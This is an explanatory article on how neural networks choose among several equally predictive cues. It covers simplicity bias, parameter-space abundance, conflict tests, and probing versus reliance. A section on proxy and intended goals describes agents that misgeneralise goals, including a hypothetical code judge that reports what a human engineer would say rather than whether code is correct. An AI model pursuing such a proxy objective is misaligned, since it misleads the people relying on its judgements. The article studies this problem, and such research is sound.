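# Which of several perfectly predictive features a neural network comes to rely on

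## Training data that leave the choice of cue open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. In image classification, each example pairs a picture with a label, and often more than one property of the picture predicts the label. If every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, a network can score perfectly by detecting either cows or grass. A *cue* is any property of the input that a network could use to predict the label (many papers say "feature"). A cue is *fully predictive* if it alone gives the right label for every training example, and a training set with two or more fully predictive cues is *ambiguous*.

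Networks trained on ambiguous data tend to rely on one cue far more than on the others, and researchers disagree about what determines the choice. Proposed factors include how simple the cue is, how many parameter settings implement it, how easily it can be extracted from the input, what the network learned in earlier training, and chance. The choice matters when the network is given inputs for which the cues predict different labels, such as a photo of a cow on a beach.

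Animals face the same ambiguity. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that learned to navigate a complex maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. Colour and smell were both fully predictive in that maze, so counting correct turns could not have shown which one the rats used. The story comes from a personal communication, not a published experiment, so it serves only as an illustration.

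### Why a training loss of zero settles so little

Training starts from random parameter values. The network computes its outputs for the training examples, and a *loss function* turns the mismatch between outputs and labels into a single number:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $f_\theta$ for the function they define, and $\ell$ for the penalty on one example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. The gradient of $L$ is the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise the loss fastest. *Gradient descent* repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

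The loss depends on the network only through its outputs at the $n$ training inputs. Two networks that agree on those inputs have the same loss, however differently they behave everywhere else. Networks in practical use often have far more parameters than training examples, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out, so many different solutions fit the data. Once the training error is zero, the loss cannot rank these solutions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, the preference among them then comes from the training algorithm, the initial values, the way the parameters enter the function, and the path that training takes. (The usual classification loss only approaches zero, so in practice researchers count any network below a small threshold as a solution.)

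A held-out test set usually doesn't reveal which cue a network relies on, because a test set drawn from the same source as the training data carries the same coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A small, fully connected network did very well on new images of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between location and class, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on location.

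*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. The paper reports signs of this in every application it examined, from medical imaging to language processing. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) gives the formal reason, which is that training estimates error on data from the training domain, so the objective does not determine performance outside that domain.

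### A worked example with three cues

Suppose that every training image labelled 1 shows a small red circle, every image labelled 2 a medium-sized green triangle, and every image labelled 3 a large blue square. Colour, shape and scale each predict the label perfectly. If the trained network then labels a small blue triangle 3, it relied on colour. A label of 2 indicates shape, and a label of 1 indicates scale. A test on inputs like this, where the cues point to different labels, is called a *conflict test*.

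Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) created this design in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* for a machine version of a card-sorting test from neuroscience. They picture all combinations of cue values as a grid, with the ambiguous training images on the diagonal and the conflicting images off it. Some papers therefore call the ambiguous images a diagonal set.

A single odd image proves little, so the experimenter tests every combination. With $K$ cues and $L$ classes there are $L^K$ of them. Write $i_k$ for the label to which cue $k$ points. The accuracy for cue $k$ is the share of combinations on which the network answers $i_k$:

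$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f)=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K})=i_k\big]$$

A network that follows cue $k$ perfectly scores 1 on this measure for cue $k$ and $1/L$ for any other cue $m$. When only the value of cue $m$ changes, the network's answer stays at $i_k$, which matches exactly one of the $L$ possible values. A network therefore cannot follow two cues perfectly at once. In the example, a network that goes purely by colour agrees with shape on 9 of the 27 combinations.

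The network's score of $1/L$ for shape equals that of random guessing, but the network is not guessing. It gets this score because the average includes combinations in which colour and shape agree. On the 18 combinations where they disagree, it scores zero for shape. A reported accuracy of 33% on the unused cue and one of 0% may therefore describe the same behaviour, depending on which images the researchers counted.

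Conflict tests also cover only the cues that the experimenter labelled. On photographs of faces, Scimeca and colleagues found that none of their three labelled cues accounted for the networks' accuracy, and they suspected that the networks used another, unlabelled cue.

### Reliance and decodability

*Reliance* is the degree to which a network's output changes with a cue. Researchers measure it with the conflict test and also by shuffling. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) replace one cue's value in each test example with a value drawn independently from the data, so that the cue no longer carries any information about the label. They leave the rest of the input and the label alone. The network needed that cue if accuracy falls to chance, and ignored it if nothing changes. For the 27-image example, a network that uses only colour would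 score as follows.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| New images like the training images | 100% |
| All 27 combinations, colour counted as correct | 100% |
| All 27 combinations, shape counted as correct | 33% |
| Only combinations where colour and shape disagree, shape counted as correct | 0% |
| Images like the training images, colour shuffled | 33% |
| Images like the training images, shape shuffled | 100% |

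Accuracy after shuffling can miss a cue that a network uses only weakly. A network might rely mostly on colour and slightly on shape. Shuffling shape would then change its raw output scores but never its answer, so accuracy would stay at 100%. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues therefore compare these scores as well, and call a network invariant to a cue only if the scores stay essentially identical after shuffling.

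*Decodability*, a different kind of measure, is how accurately a simple linear classifier can predict a cue, say colour, from the activations of one layer of a trained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measure it in *What shapes feature representations?* by freezing the network, recording the layer's activations for a set of images, and fitting the classifier to them. The classifier's accuracy shows how much information about colour the layer holds in an easily readable form, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

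Researchers can decode a feature from a network that does not rely on it. Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from upper layers of untrained networks, which had learned no task that could use colour. The review *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) cites a case in which classifiers decoded a property that researchers had injected at random into half of the inputs.

More recent work finds mismatches in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer they had trained to count simple shapes. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and carries a list of numbers, called activations, for each patch through its layers. They copied the activations for one object from a run on a two-object image into a run on a one-object image, and checked whether the answer changed from one to two. Copying activations in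 the middle layers changed the answer, although a linear classifier could recover the count from them only vaguely. In the final layers, the classifier read the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect. The experiment used one network and 20 pairs of toy images, so it is little evidence of how common such mismatches are, but it is enough to show that neither measure can replace the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also distinguishes information that a network represents from information that it uses, and likewise recommends removing or changing the information to see whether the later computation changes as expected.

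In early experiments, Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on two fully predictive cues and measured how well each cue could be decoded from the networks. Their results are direct evidence of which cue the networks represented more clearly, but only indirect evidence of which one they relied on.

### Perfect and imperfect cues

*Predictiveness* is how often a cue gives the right training label. Experiments on cue preference use one of three arrangements, and discussions often conflate them.

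When every cue predicts the training labels perfectly, a network can fit them equally well using any one cue. Any consistent preference must therefore come from something other than the training loss.

When one cue is perfect and another is not, the loss favours the perfect one. Suppose shape is always right and colour is right 90% of the time. A network that relies on colour gets a tenth of its training examples wrong, and further training could still lower its loss. If it relies on colour anyway, something has outweighed the loss, which is a stronger finding than a preference between two perfect cues. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets for both cases. In one, a simple cue and many complex cues are all perfect. In its noisy counterpart, the simple cue allows at most 95% accuracy, while the complex cues stay perfect.

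When every cue is imperfect, a network can lower its loss by combining them. Suppose two labels are equally common and two cues are right 90% and 80% of the time, with independent errors. The best possible predictor always answers with the 90% cue, but it is about 97% confident when the cues agree and only 69% confident when they disagree. Because its confidence depends on both cues, some reliance on the weaker one is not a sign of bias, though answering with the weaker cue when the two conflict would be. Hermann and Lampinen also used imperfect cues, with a hard cue fixed at 90% and an easy cue whose predictiveness they varied from 50% upwards.

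D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure. Their example of structural failure is a network that relied on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, and their judgement may have used information that the photograph lacks. The most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink, even though the ink will be absent when the network is helping to make the diagnosis. With an ambiguous training set, by contrast, a network that used only the intended cue would fit the data as well as one that used another cue.

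Training sets in which several cues each predict the label perfectly are mostly made for experiments. Large natural image collections contain some exceptions, such as cows on beaches rather than on grass. Experimental findings apply to these collections only to the extent that the exceptions are too rare, or affect training too weakly, to change which cue the network relies on.

### Proxy goals and intended goals

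In *reinforcement learning*, a system called the agent takes actions in an environment, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. The *intended goal* is the objective that the designers want the agent to pursue. A *proxy goal* is a different objective that earns the same reward in training but requires different actions elsewhere. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the coin in a video game always lies at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn identical rewards.

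Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formally define a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). One of their examples is a system trained to judge whether computer code is correct, with labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. "Report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" are then equally good policies, but they give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

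*Goal misgeneralisation* is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, alongside an expert partner that always knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralisation by skilfully following the partner past every obstacle while accumulating negative reward. The reward had been correct throughout, unlike in *goal misspecification*, where the goal that a developer or user gives the system is itself an imperfect proxy (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

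Definitions of goal misgeneralisation vary. Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like an unoptimised routine. Shah, Varma and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and require that the system could still do the intended task after a little further tuning. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally, so "the agent pursues the proxy" describes behaviour, much as "the network follows colour" does.

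Proxies, like cues, can be imperfect. In another experiment by Shah, Varma and colleagues, an agent earned reward for apples and none for shields, but shields protected it from monsters, which were almost always present during its short training episodes. In longer episodes, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. The researchers note that training contained the information needed to distinguish the two goals, but agents with the wrong goal did well enough without using it.

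Langosco and colleagues regard the existence of a proxy as necessary for goal misgeneralisation but not sufficient. Friedl and colleagues consider environments that are ambiguous between the intended objective and one that diverges badly from it outside the training distributions. They prove that if a training method may return any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions, it may return one that pursues the wrong objective. The theorem establishes only that this can happen, and it assumes that the method does not favour some capable agents over others, as real training methods may. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the problem as one of predicting what an agent will do on unfamiliar inputs from its training history and its behaviour on familiar ones.

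## The view that the simplest sufficient cue wins

One proposed answer is that a network relies only on the simplest cue that gets the training labels right. This is a strong version of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to compute simple functions when more complex ones fit the data equally well. Researchers had mostly used simplicity bias to explain why networks with enough capacity to memorise random labels still do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argued in 2020 that the bias also has drawbacks, because it can be strong enough that a network uses only the simplest cue. They also defined "simple" in advance. Without such a definition the view would be nearly empty, since anyone could call whichever cue the network picked the simple one.

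### Counting linear pieces

A network's decision boundary is the surface where its predicted label changes. Shah and colleagues measure a cue's complexity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible from that cue alone.

Their synthetic cues are single numbers, so each piece is a threshold on the number line. In a *linear* cue, examples labelled +1 fall between 0.1 and 1 and examples labelled −1 fall between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold at zero separates them. In a *k-slab* cue, the examples fall into $k$ separate regions whose labels alternate along the line. A 3-slab cue has negatives in the middle and positives on both sides, so it takes two thresholds, and in general a $k$-slab cue takes $k-1$. All these cues are fully predictive and differ only in how many times the label flips along the line.

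The researchers used these blocks to build datasets with 50 cues each. One dataset, LMS-5, has one linear cue and 49 independent 5-slab cues. Another, MS-(5,7), has one 5-slab cue, 49 7-slab cues and no linear cue. A random rotation then mixes the 50 numbers, so a network has to find the direction of each cue.

In the image version, each image has a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset stacked on top of a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The digit corresponds to the linear cue and the photograph to the slabs.

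### Which cue the networks used

After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled either the simplest cue or all the others, and measured how well the networks' outputs still ranked positive examples above negative ones. A score of 1.00 means perfect ranking, and 0.50 is chance. The slab rows below are for networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, and the image row covers four standard convolutional networks.

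| Training data | Simplest cue shuffled | All other cues shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear cue and 49 5-slab cues | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear cue and 249 5-slab cues | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab cue and 49 7-slab cues | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab cue and 249 7-slab cues | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit and photograph | 0.50 to 0.53 | 1.00 |

Scrambling the complex cues also barely changed the raw outputs, which rules out even weak reliance on them. The networks relied on a single simple cue even when 249 complex ones were available. Networks of the same kind could learn the complex cues, reaching 100% accuracy on the slabs when the simple cue was removed from the data. On the photographs alone, GoogLeNet reached 95.4%. The image comparison was therefore slightly unequal, since the digit was easier to classify perfectly on new images, and the slab data are cleaner evidence.

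The pattern held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, for three optimisers (SGD, Adam and RMSProp) and four activation functions, and with dropout and weight decay, two common ways of discouraging overfitting. Making the initial weights ten times smaller or larger than usual did not change it, and neither did using other pairings of digits and photographs. It held even when the linear cue was right only 95% of the time. However, a spectral analysis in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that networks trained on the digit-and-photograph task do respond to the photographs.

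Only changing the network's initial weights weakened the preference. The researchers first trained a network on 7-slab cues alone, blended its weights with random ones, and then trained the blend on data that included a linear cue. Blends that were at least half random ended up using only the linear cue. Blends with less randomness still relied partly on the slabs, though much less than before. Even a network that started with no random component learned to use the linear cue.

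Two standard remedies did little. The first was to average the outputs of several independently trained networks. When all cues were equally simple 5-slabs, networks with different random starts relied on different cues, and averaging ten of them raised test accuracy from about 75% to about 95%. When the data included one simpler cue, a noisy linear one, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so averaging did not improve accuracy.

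The second remedy, adversarial training, trains a network on inputs altered, within a size limit, to raise its loss. Shah and colleagues built data in which ten 5-slab cues had narrow gaps between the classes and ten 7-slab cues had wide ones. A network using only the 5-slab cues could in principle resist alterations up to size 0.30, and one using all the cues could resist up to 0.62. The trained networks resisted alterations up to 0.25 by combining several 5-slab cues. Beyond 0.30, training failed and accuracy was at chance, because the networks did not begin to use the 7-slab cues.

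On the digit-and-photograph images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 98% or 99%, but the paper reports that the networks still ignored the photographs. The supporting table seems to contradict this, because it lists accuracies near 50% when the photographs were shuffled, which would mean that the networks needed them. The table matches the text only if the digits were shuffled instead.

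### A proof for one linear and one 3-slab cue

Theorem 1 of the same paper covers a stripped-down case. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input consists of $d$ numbers:

$$x_1=y,\qquad x_2=\frac{y+1}{2}\,\varepsilon,\qquad x_3,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is +1 or −1 at random. The first number is a linear cue. The second is a 3-slab cue, equal to zero for every negative example and to +1 or −1 for a positive one. The rest is noise. The network has one hidden layer of $k$ units:

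$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_{ij}x_i\Big)$$

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones by zero. Each $v_j$ stays fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt k$, and training adjusts only the $w_{ij}$, which start as random numbers with the very small variance $1/(dk\log^4 d)$. The loss on an example is the *hinge loss*, $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$, which reaches zero as soon as the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. After a small number of gradient steps on large batches, with high probability, every hidden unit satisfies

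$$|w_{1j}|=\frac{2}{\sqrt k}\Big(1-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\log d}}\Big)+O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\Big),\qquad |w_{2j}|=O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\Big)$$

where $c$ is a constant. Leaving logarithms aside, the weight on the linear cue is larger than the weight on the slab cue by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The slab weight has barely moved from its random starting value, yet the test error is already close to zero.

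The reason is the gradient. While every example still has some loss, each example that activates unit $j$ changes the unit's weights in proportion to $v_j\,y\,x$. For the linear cue, $y x_1$ equals 1 on every example, so the changes add up and the weight grows by about $\eta v_j/2$ per step of size $\eta$. For the slab cue, $y x_2$ is 0 on negative examples and either $+1$ or $-1$ on positive ones, so the changes nearly cancel. The remainder is proportional to the slab weight itself, so the bound on that weight grows by a factor of only $1+\eta/4$ per step.

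After about $4/\eta$ steps, the linear weight has reached $2v_j$, while the bound on the slab weight has grown from a tiny initial value by a factor of at most $e\approx2.7$. By then $y f(x)$ is close to 1 on all examples, so the hinge loss has almost vanished, along with the gradient that could have increased the slab weight.

The proof needs the slab weight to start small, because this weight grows faster the larger it is. It also needs training to be short, because the slab weight grows geometrically while the linear weight grows by equal steps. Finally, it relies on the hinge loss, which gives a constant push up to a fixed point and none after it. With the usual classification loss, training could keep changing the weights for a long time, and Theorem 1 does not cover that phase. In the experiments, the outcome was the same with larger initial weights and much longer training.

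The proof is also narrower than the view it supports. The slab cue's average correlation with the label is zero, so a network whose weights start near zero gets almost no initial push towards using it. But symmetric 5-slab and 7-slab cues both have zero correlation with the label, so this alone does not explain why networks relied on the 5-slab cue. The evidence for that preference is experimental.

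### Two kinds of margin

Earlier theory had led people to expect networks to use every available cue. Linear networks trained by gradient descent on data that a straight boundary can separate converge to the linear classifier with the largest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Larger networks would use every cue if they also maximised the margin.

The data of Theorem 1 show why, if we ignore the noise. The positive examples lie at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and the negatives at $(-1,0)$. The straight boundary $x_1=0$ uses only the linear cue and is at distance 1 from every example. A bent boundary halfway between the classes uses both cues and is at distance $\sqrt5/2\approx1.12$. This gain is small, but with 49 slab cues instead of one, the distance would be $\sqrt{53}/2\approx3.6$. A network that relies on the linear cue alone gives up most of this margin, so smaller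 changes to the input can change its answers. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would make the network wrong on as many inputs as possible, and 99.6% of the size of that change was in the linear cue.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give a result that takes away much of the surprise. They study a one-hidden-layer network in the limit of infinitely many units, with the usual classification loss and starting weights that allow the hidden units to adapt to the data. An earlier theorem says that if training converges in this setting, it converges to the network with the largest *output* margin: the largest value of

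$$\min_{(x,y)}\,y f(x)$$

among networks whose weights have a fixed total size. Morwani and colleagues prove that for a broad class of data this network is unique and reads only the linear cue. Roughly, a hidden unit has a limited budget of weight. Whatever it spends on a slab cue raises its response to positives on one side and lowers it for positives on the other, so the worst-placed examples gain nothing.

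A network can thus maximise its output margin even when the examples lie close to its decision boundary. Whether Theorem 1 is surprising depends on whether one expected training to maximise the output margin or the distance to the boundary.

The 2023 theorem requires that the cues be independent given the label, that exactly one be linearly separable, and that this cue's gap be at least as wide as the spacing of the slabs. It complements Theorem 1, which describes the first few steps of training with a loss that vanishes, by describing where training ends up with a loss that never does. The researchers also prove a weaker result, on a much more specialized dataset, for networks whose weights hardly move during training.

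Other theoretical work also supports this view. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021), small networks converge to a linear max-margin solution on data where every example has a mirror image with the opposite label. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) drops such assumptions about the data, but it proves only that a simplicity bias is present, without identifying which features the network learns.

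### Simplicity as dependence on a few directions

Counting pieces requires an experimenter to know the cues beforehand, but a definition proposed by Morwani and colleagues does not. They say a trained network has simplicity bias if its output depends approximately on only a few directions in the input space, even though the remaining directions hold enough information for another network to classify accurately. To test this, they split each input $x$ into its part $Px$ along those few directions and the rest, $P_\perp x$, and combine $Px$ from one example with $P_\perp x$ from another.

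The experiments used small networks that classified images from the activations of ResNet-50, a large, frozen image network. The datasets included Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, and Waterbirds, which contains images of water birds and land birds.

| Dataset | Directions in $P$ | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with the rest swapped | Agreement with the label of the swapped-in rest |
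|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Digit and photograph | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

Between one and ten of the 2,048 directions nearly determined the predicted class, although new networks trained on the other directions still classified well. This evidence is closer to ordinary photographs, with two reservations. First, swapping the values along the other directions changed the raw outputs by 25% to 39% in relative terms, far from the near-perfect invariance found with slab cues. Second, a single direction among the activations of ResNet-50 may already combine colour, texture and shape, so a network that depends on one direction could still be relying on several cues that a person would name separately.

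The definition led to a better remedy than plain averaging. The researchers removed the directions that a first network used and trained a second network on what was left. The two networks' mistakes were less alike than those of a pair trained independently, and their average was more robust to noise added to the activations.

### When the simple cue settles only part of the label

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, first circulated as *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*, asked what happens when the simple cue is not sufficient. In the training images, the digit 1 appeared with photographs of cars and cats, and the digit 2 with dogs and trucks. The label was always the class of the photograph, so the photograph was fully predictive, while the digit only narrowed the label to two options.

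The trained network, a ResNet-18, used the digits first, even though the photographs alone determined the label. On test images that combined digits and photographs freely, it classified 99.7% of those with the digit 1 as "car" or "cat", whatever the photograph showed. It labelled a dog next to a 1 as a cat 99% of the time. When Du reversed the arrangement, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph only narrowed it down, the network followed the digit on 99.2% of test images. With a white patch in one corner as a third cue, networks relied on the patch first, then the digit, then the photograph.

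In the first experiment the photograph alone was sufficient, so if the simplest sufficient cue wins, the network should have used only the photograph, but it used both cues. A likely reason is that the two-stage rule is easier to learn. A network that uses the digit first has to tell cars from cats and dogs from trucks, but never cats from dogs or cars from trucks. If so, the bias is toward simplicity of the whole function, and the network relies on a single cue only when that cue is sufficient for the whole task. Du cautions that the data were synthetic and that such clean hierarchies may be hard to observe in practice.

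### What counts as simple in natural data

The main objection to the view is that its central term, simplicity, is not always measured. Slab cues have known piece counts because researchers built them that way, but nobody counted the pieces needed to tell a car from a truck. Shah and colleagues plausibly treat the digit as the simpler half, but by analogy with the linear cue rather than by measurement. Morwani and colleagues similarly complain that this line of work uses carefully constructed datasets, which let researchers avoid defining a feature.

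The number of thresholds a cue needs also depends on how the input is encoded. The 3-slab cue of Theorem 1 takes the values −1, 0 and +1 and needs two thresholds. If the network received $x_2^2$ in place of $x_2$, the same cue would need only one. If a network's early layers have learned such a transformation, the ranking of cues by simplicity may therefore differ from the one the experimenter wrote down.

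There are other definitions of "simple", and they don't obviously agree. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks learn noisy logical features, finds no consensus on what the word means. The candidates it lists include functions that vary slowly with the input, cues that a linear classifier can read from an untrained network, low-dimensional projections, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function.

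Two of these measures of simplicity, program length and the number of pieces in the boundary, can easily conflict. A linear boundary with thousands of arbitrary weights has one piece but takes a long program to specify. Checking whether a string has an odd number of ones takes one line of code, but the answer flips each time the count goes up by one, so the number of pieces grows with the length of the string. For a picture of a cow on grass, it is unclear which measures would rank the cow as simpler than the grass, or whether they would all give the same ranking.

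Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity by description length. On their account, a network behaves like a compressor that minimises the length of the rule plus the length of the labels given that rule. If two cues are both fully predictive, the labels need no further description under either rule, so the cue with the shorter rule should win however much data there is. That matches the slab experiments, provided that fewer pieces also means a shorter description. If the simpler cue is imperfect, the more complex one should win once there is enough data for the savings on labels to outweigh its longer rule. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the cues that networks used shifted with the amount of data as the theory predicts.

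On constructed data, the view has passed a test it could have failed, because researchers ranked the cues by simplicity before training and networks used the one ranked simplest. For natural images, there is still no agreed ranking to test. The definition by Morwani and colleagues applies to natural images, but their method finds the few directions that matter by examining a trained network, so it can describe which cue the network uses but can't predict it.

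## The view that the cue with the most solutions in parameter space wins

When simple cues do win, one explanation is that more of the network's possible parameter settings rely on them. Each setting is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Many points fit an ambiguous training set. At some of them the network follows colour, at others it follows shape, and at others it follows no single cue. If the colour points fill much more of the space than the shape points, a training run that starts at a random point and stops once it fits the data will probably end at a colour point.

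Scimeca and colleagues argued for this view in the 2021 study that introduced the grid of cue combinations. To explain why some cues have more solutions, they drew on *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The argument holds only if simple cues correspond to more parameter settings than complex ones and gradient descent arrives at each cue roughly in proportion to its share of the settings.

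This view depends heavily on its first premise. With three cues of three values each, the training set fixes the answer for 3 of the 27 combinations. A network can label the other 24 in $3^{24}$ ways, about 280 billion, and only three of these follow one cue throughout. If every labelling had the same number of parameter settings, a network that follows a single cue would almost never occur.

### How three architectures ranked the cues

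Scimeca and colleagues used two image collections. DSprites contains simple shapes on a black background, in every combination of shape, size, orientation and position. The researchers added four colours, which brought it to nearly three million images, and merged orientations that look identical, so a square turned by 90 degrees counts as unturned. UTKFace contains 33,488 photographs of faces, labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each cue had three values in the DSprites experiments and two in the UTKFace ones. Properties that were not being tested, such as position, varied at random.

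The researchers trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a convolutional network (ResNet-20) and a vision transformer, each from ten random initialisations. On DSprites, all three followed colour on nearly every image. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33% on the other cues, the score expected from relying only on colour. ResNet-20 also showed some reliance on scale, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. When the researchers left colour out of the predictive cues, scale became the dominant cue and the order of the rest stayed the same.

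No cue dominated on the faces as strongly as on DSprites, but all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues link the preference for ethnicity to the DSprites result, since skin colour is part of the ethnicity cue. The rankings varied little between initialisations. They infer from this agreement that the cause lies in the cues and not in any one architecture.

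### Three tests of the space around a solution

To compare the regions of parameter space that belong to different cues, the researchers needed networks that follow each cue, including cues that networks trained on ambiguous data hardly ever follow. They therefore trained a separate ResNet-20 for each cue on all combinations of cue values, with that cue alone determining the label. Each of these networks also fits the ambiguous set, because a rule that uses only orientation, for example, labels those images correctly too.

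The first test measured flatness, meaning how slowly the loss rises as the parameters move away from a solution $\theta$. For a small distance $\epsilon$ and random directions $r$ of length 1, the quantity

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{2}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(\theta+\epsilon r)\big]-L(\theta)\Big)$$

is proportional to the average curvature of the loss, and the researchers estimated it from 100 directions. A flat surrounding suggests a large region of good solutions. On DSprites, the loss rose fastest around the orientation solution, while plots of the loss showed a wide, flat surface around the colour solution. On the faces, ethnicity looked slightly flatter than age, but the steepest surroundings belonged to gender, which the networks had used more than age.

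Flatness is also an unreliable measure of size. In a network with ReLU units, one can multiply all the weights coming into a unit by ten and divide those going out by ten. The network still computes the same function, but the curvature of the loss changes. Valle Pérez and colleagues warn that such rescaling can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one.

The second test measured the *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which training ends at a given cue. The researchers took a network that had learned one cue, shifted its parameters randomly, and retrained it on ambiguous data for 50 epochs (passes through the training set). They measured the basin's size by how far they could shift the parameters before the retrained network stopped following its original cue. Networks shifted far from the colour solution still returned to colour, while those shifted from the other three solutions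 drifted towards colour as the shift grew. The basins, from largest to smallest, were colour, shape, scale and orientation. On the faces the order was ethnicity, gender and age, though the shifted networks did not settle on a clear cue within the 50 epochs.

The view is about how many solutions rely on each cue, but a basin of attraction is a set of starting points, and a large basin can lead to a small set of solutions. Basin size is more directly related than flatness to where a training run ends, but for that reason it explains less. If training usually produces a network that relies on colour, then colour has a large basin by definition, and the basin's size doesn't explain why training favours colour.

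Distances are also a poor guide to volumes in a space with so many dimensions. Increasing the radius of a 100,000-dimensional ball by 1% multiplies its volume by $1.01^{100{,}000}$, or about $10^{432}$. Small errors in the measured displacement, or differences in the shape of two basins, could therefore make the comparison unreliable.

For the third test, Scimeca and colleagues joined a solution for one cue to a solution for another by a curve along which the loss on the ambiguous data stays near zero. The networks along the curve usually switched cues once, and quickly. Between colour and orientation, they followed colour almost until the orientation end. Between ethnicity and gender, they followed ethnicity for more of the curve. This result shows that a network can move from one cue to another without ever fitting the training data worse. It is weak evidence of how many solutions each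 cue has, because a single curve samples very little of the space, and the procedure that finds the curve may favour some routes over others.

### The complexity of a cue

The researchers explain the differences in abundance by the *Kolmogorov complexity of a cue*. This is the length of the shortest program for a function that reproduces the cue's labels with an error below some small threshold $\delta$:

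$$K(\text{cue})=\min_{f:\;L(f)<\delta}K(f)$$

Nobody can compute this quantity in general. As a substitute, Scimeca and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-20 and looked for the smallest version that learned each cue's labels with less than 1% training error. Colour required about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even the largest version, with 273,000 parameters, did not reach the threshold when the cue was orientation.

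| Measure on DSprites | Order of the cues |
|---|---|
| Reliance after training on ambiguous data | colour, scale, shape, orientation |
| Parameters needed, fewest first | colour, scale, shape, orientation |
| Size of the basin of attraction, largest first | colour, shape, scale, orientation |

The parameter counts match the order of reliance exactly. The basin results, which Scimeca and colleagues describe as "largely following" the main ranking, reverse scale and shape. This matters because abundance is supposed to be the link between complexity and reliance. For these two cues, complexity predicts reliance correctly, but abundance, as measured by the basins, predicts the opposite order. Either the basin test is too crude to separate the two cues, or something other than abundance connects their complexity with their use.

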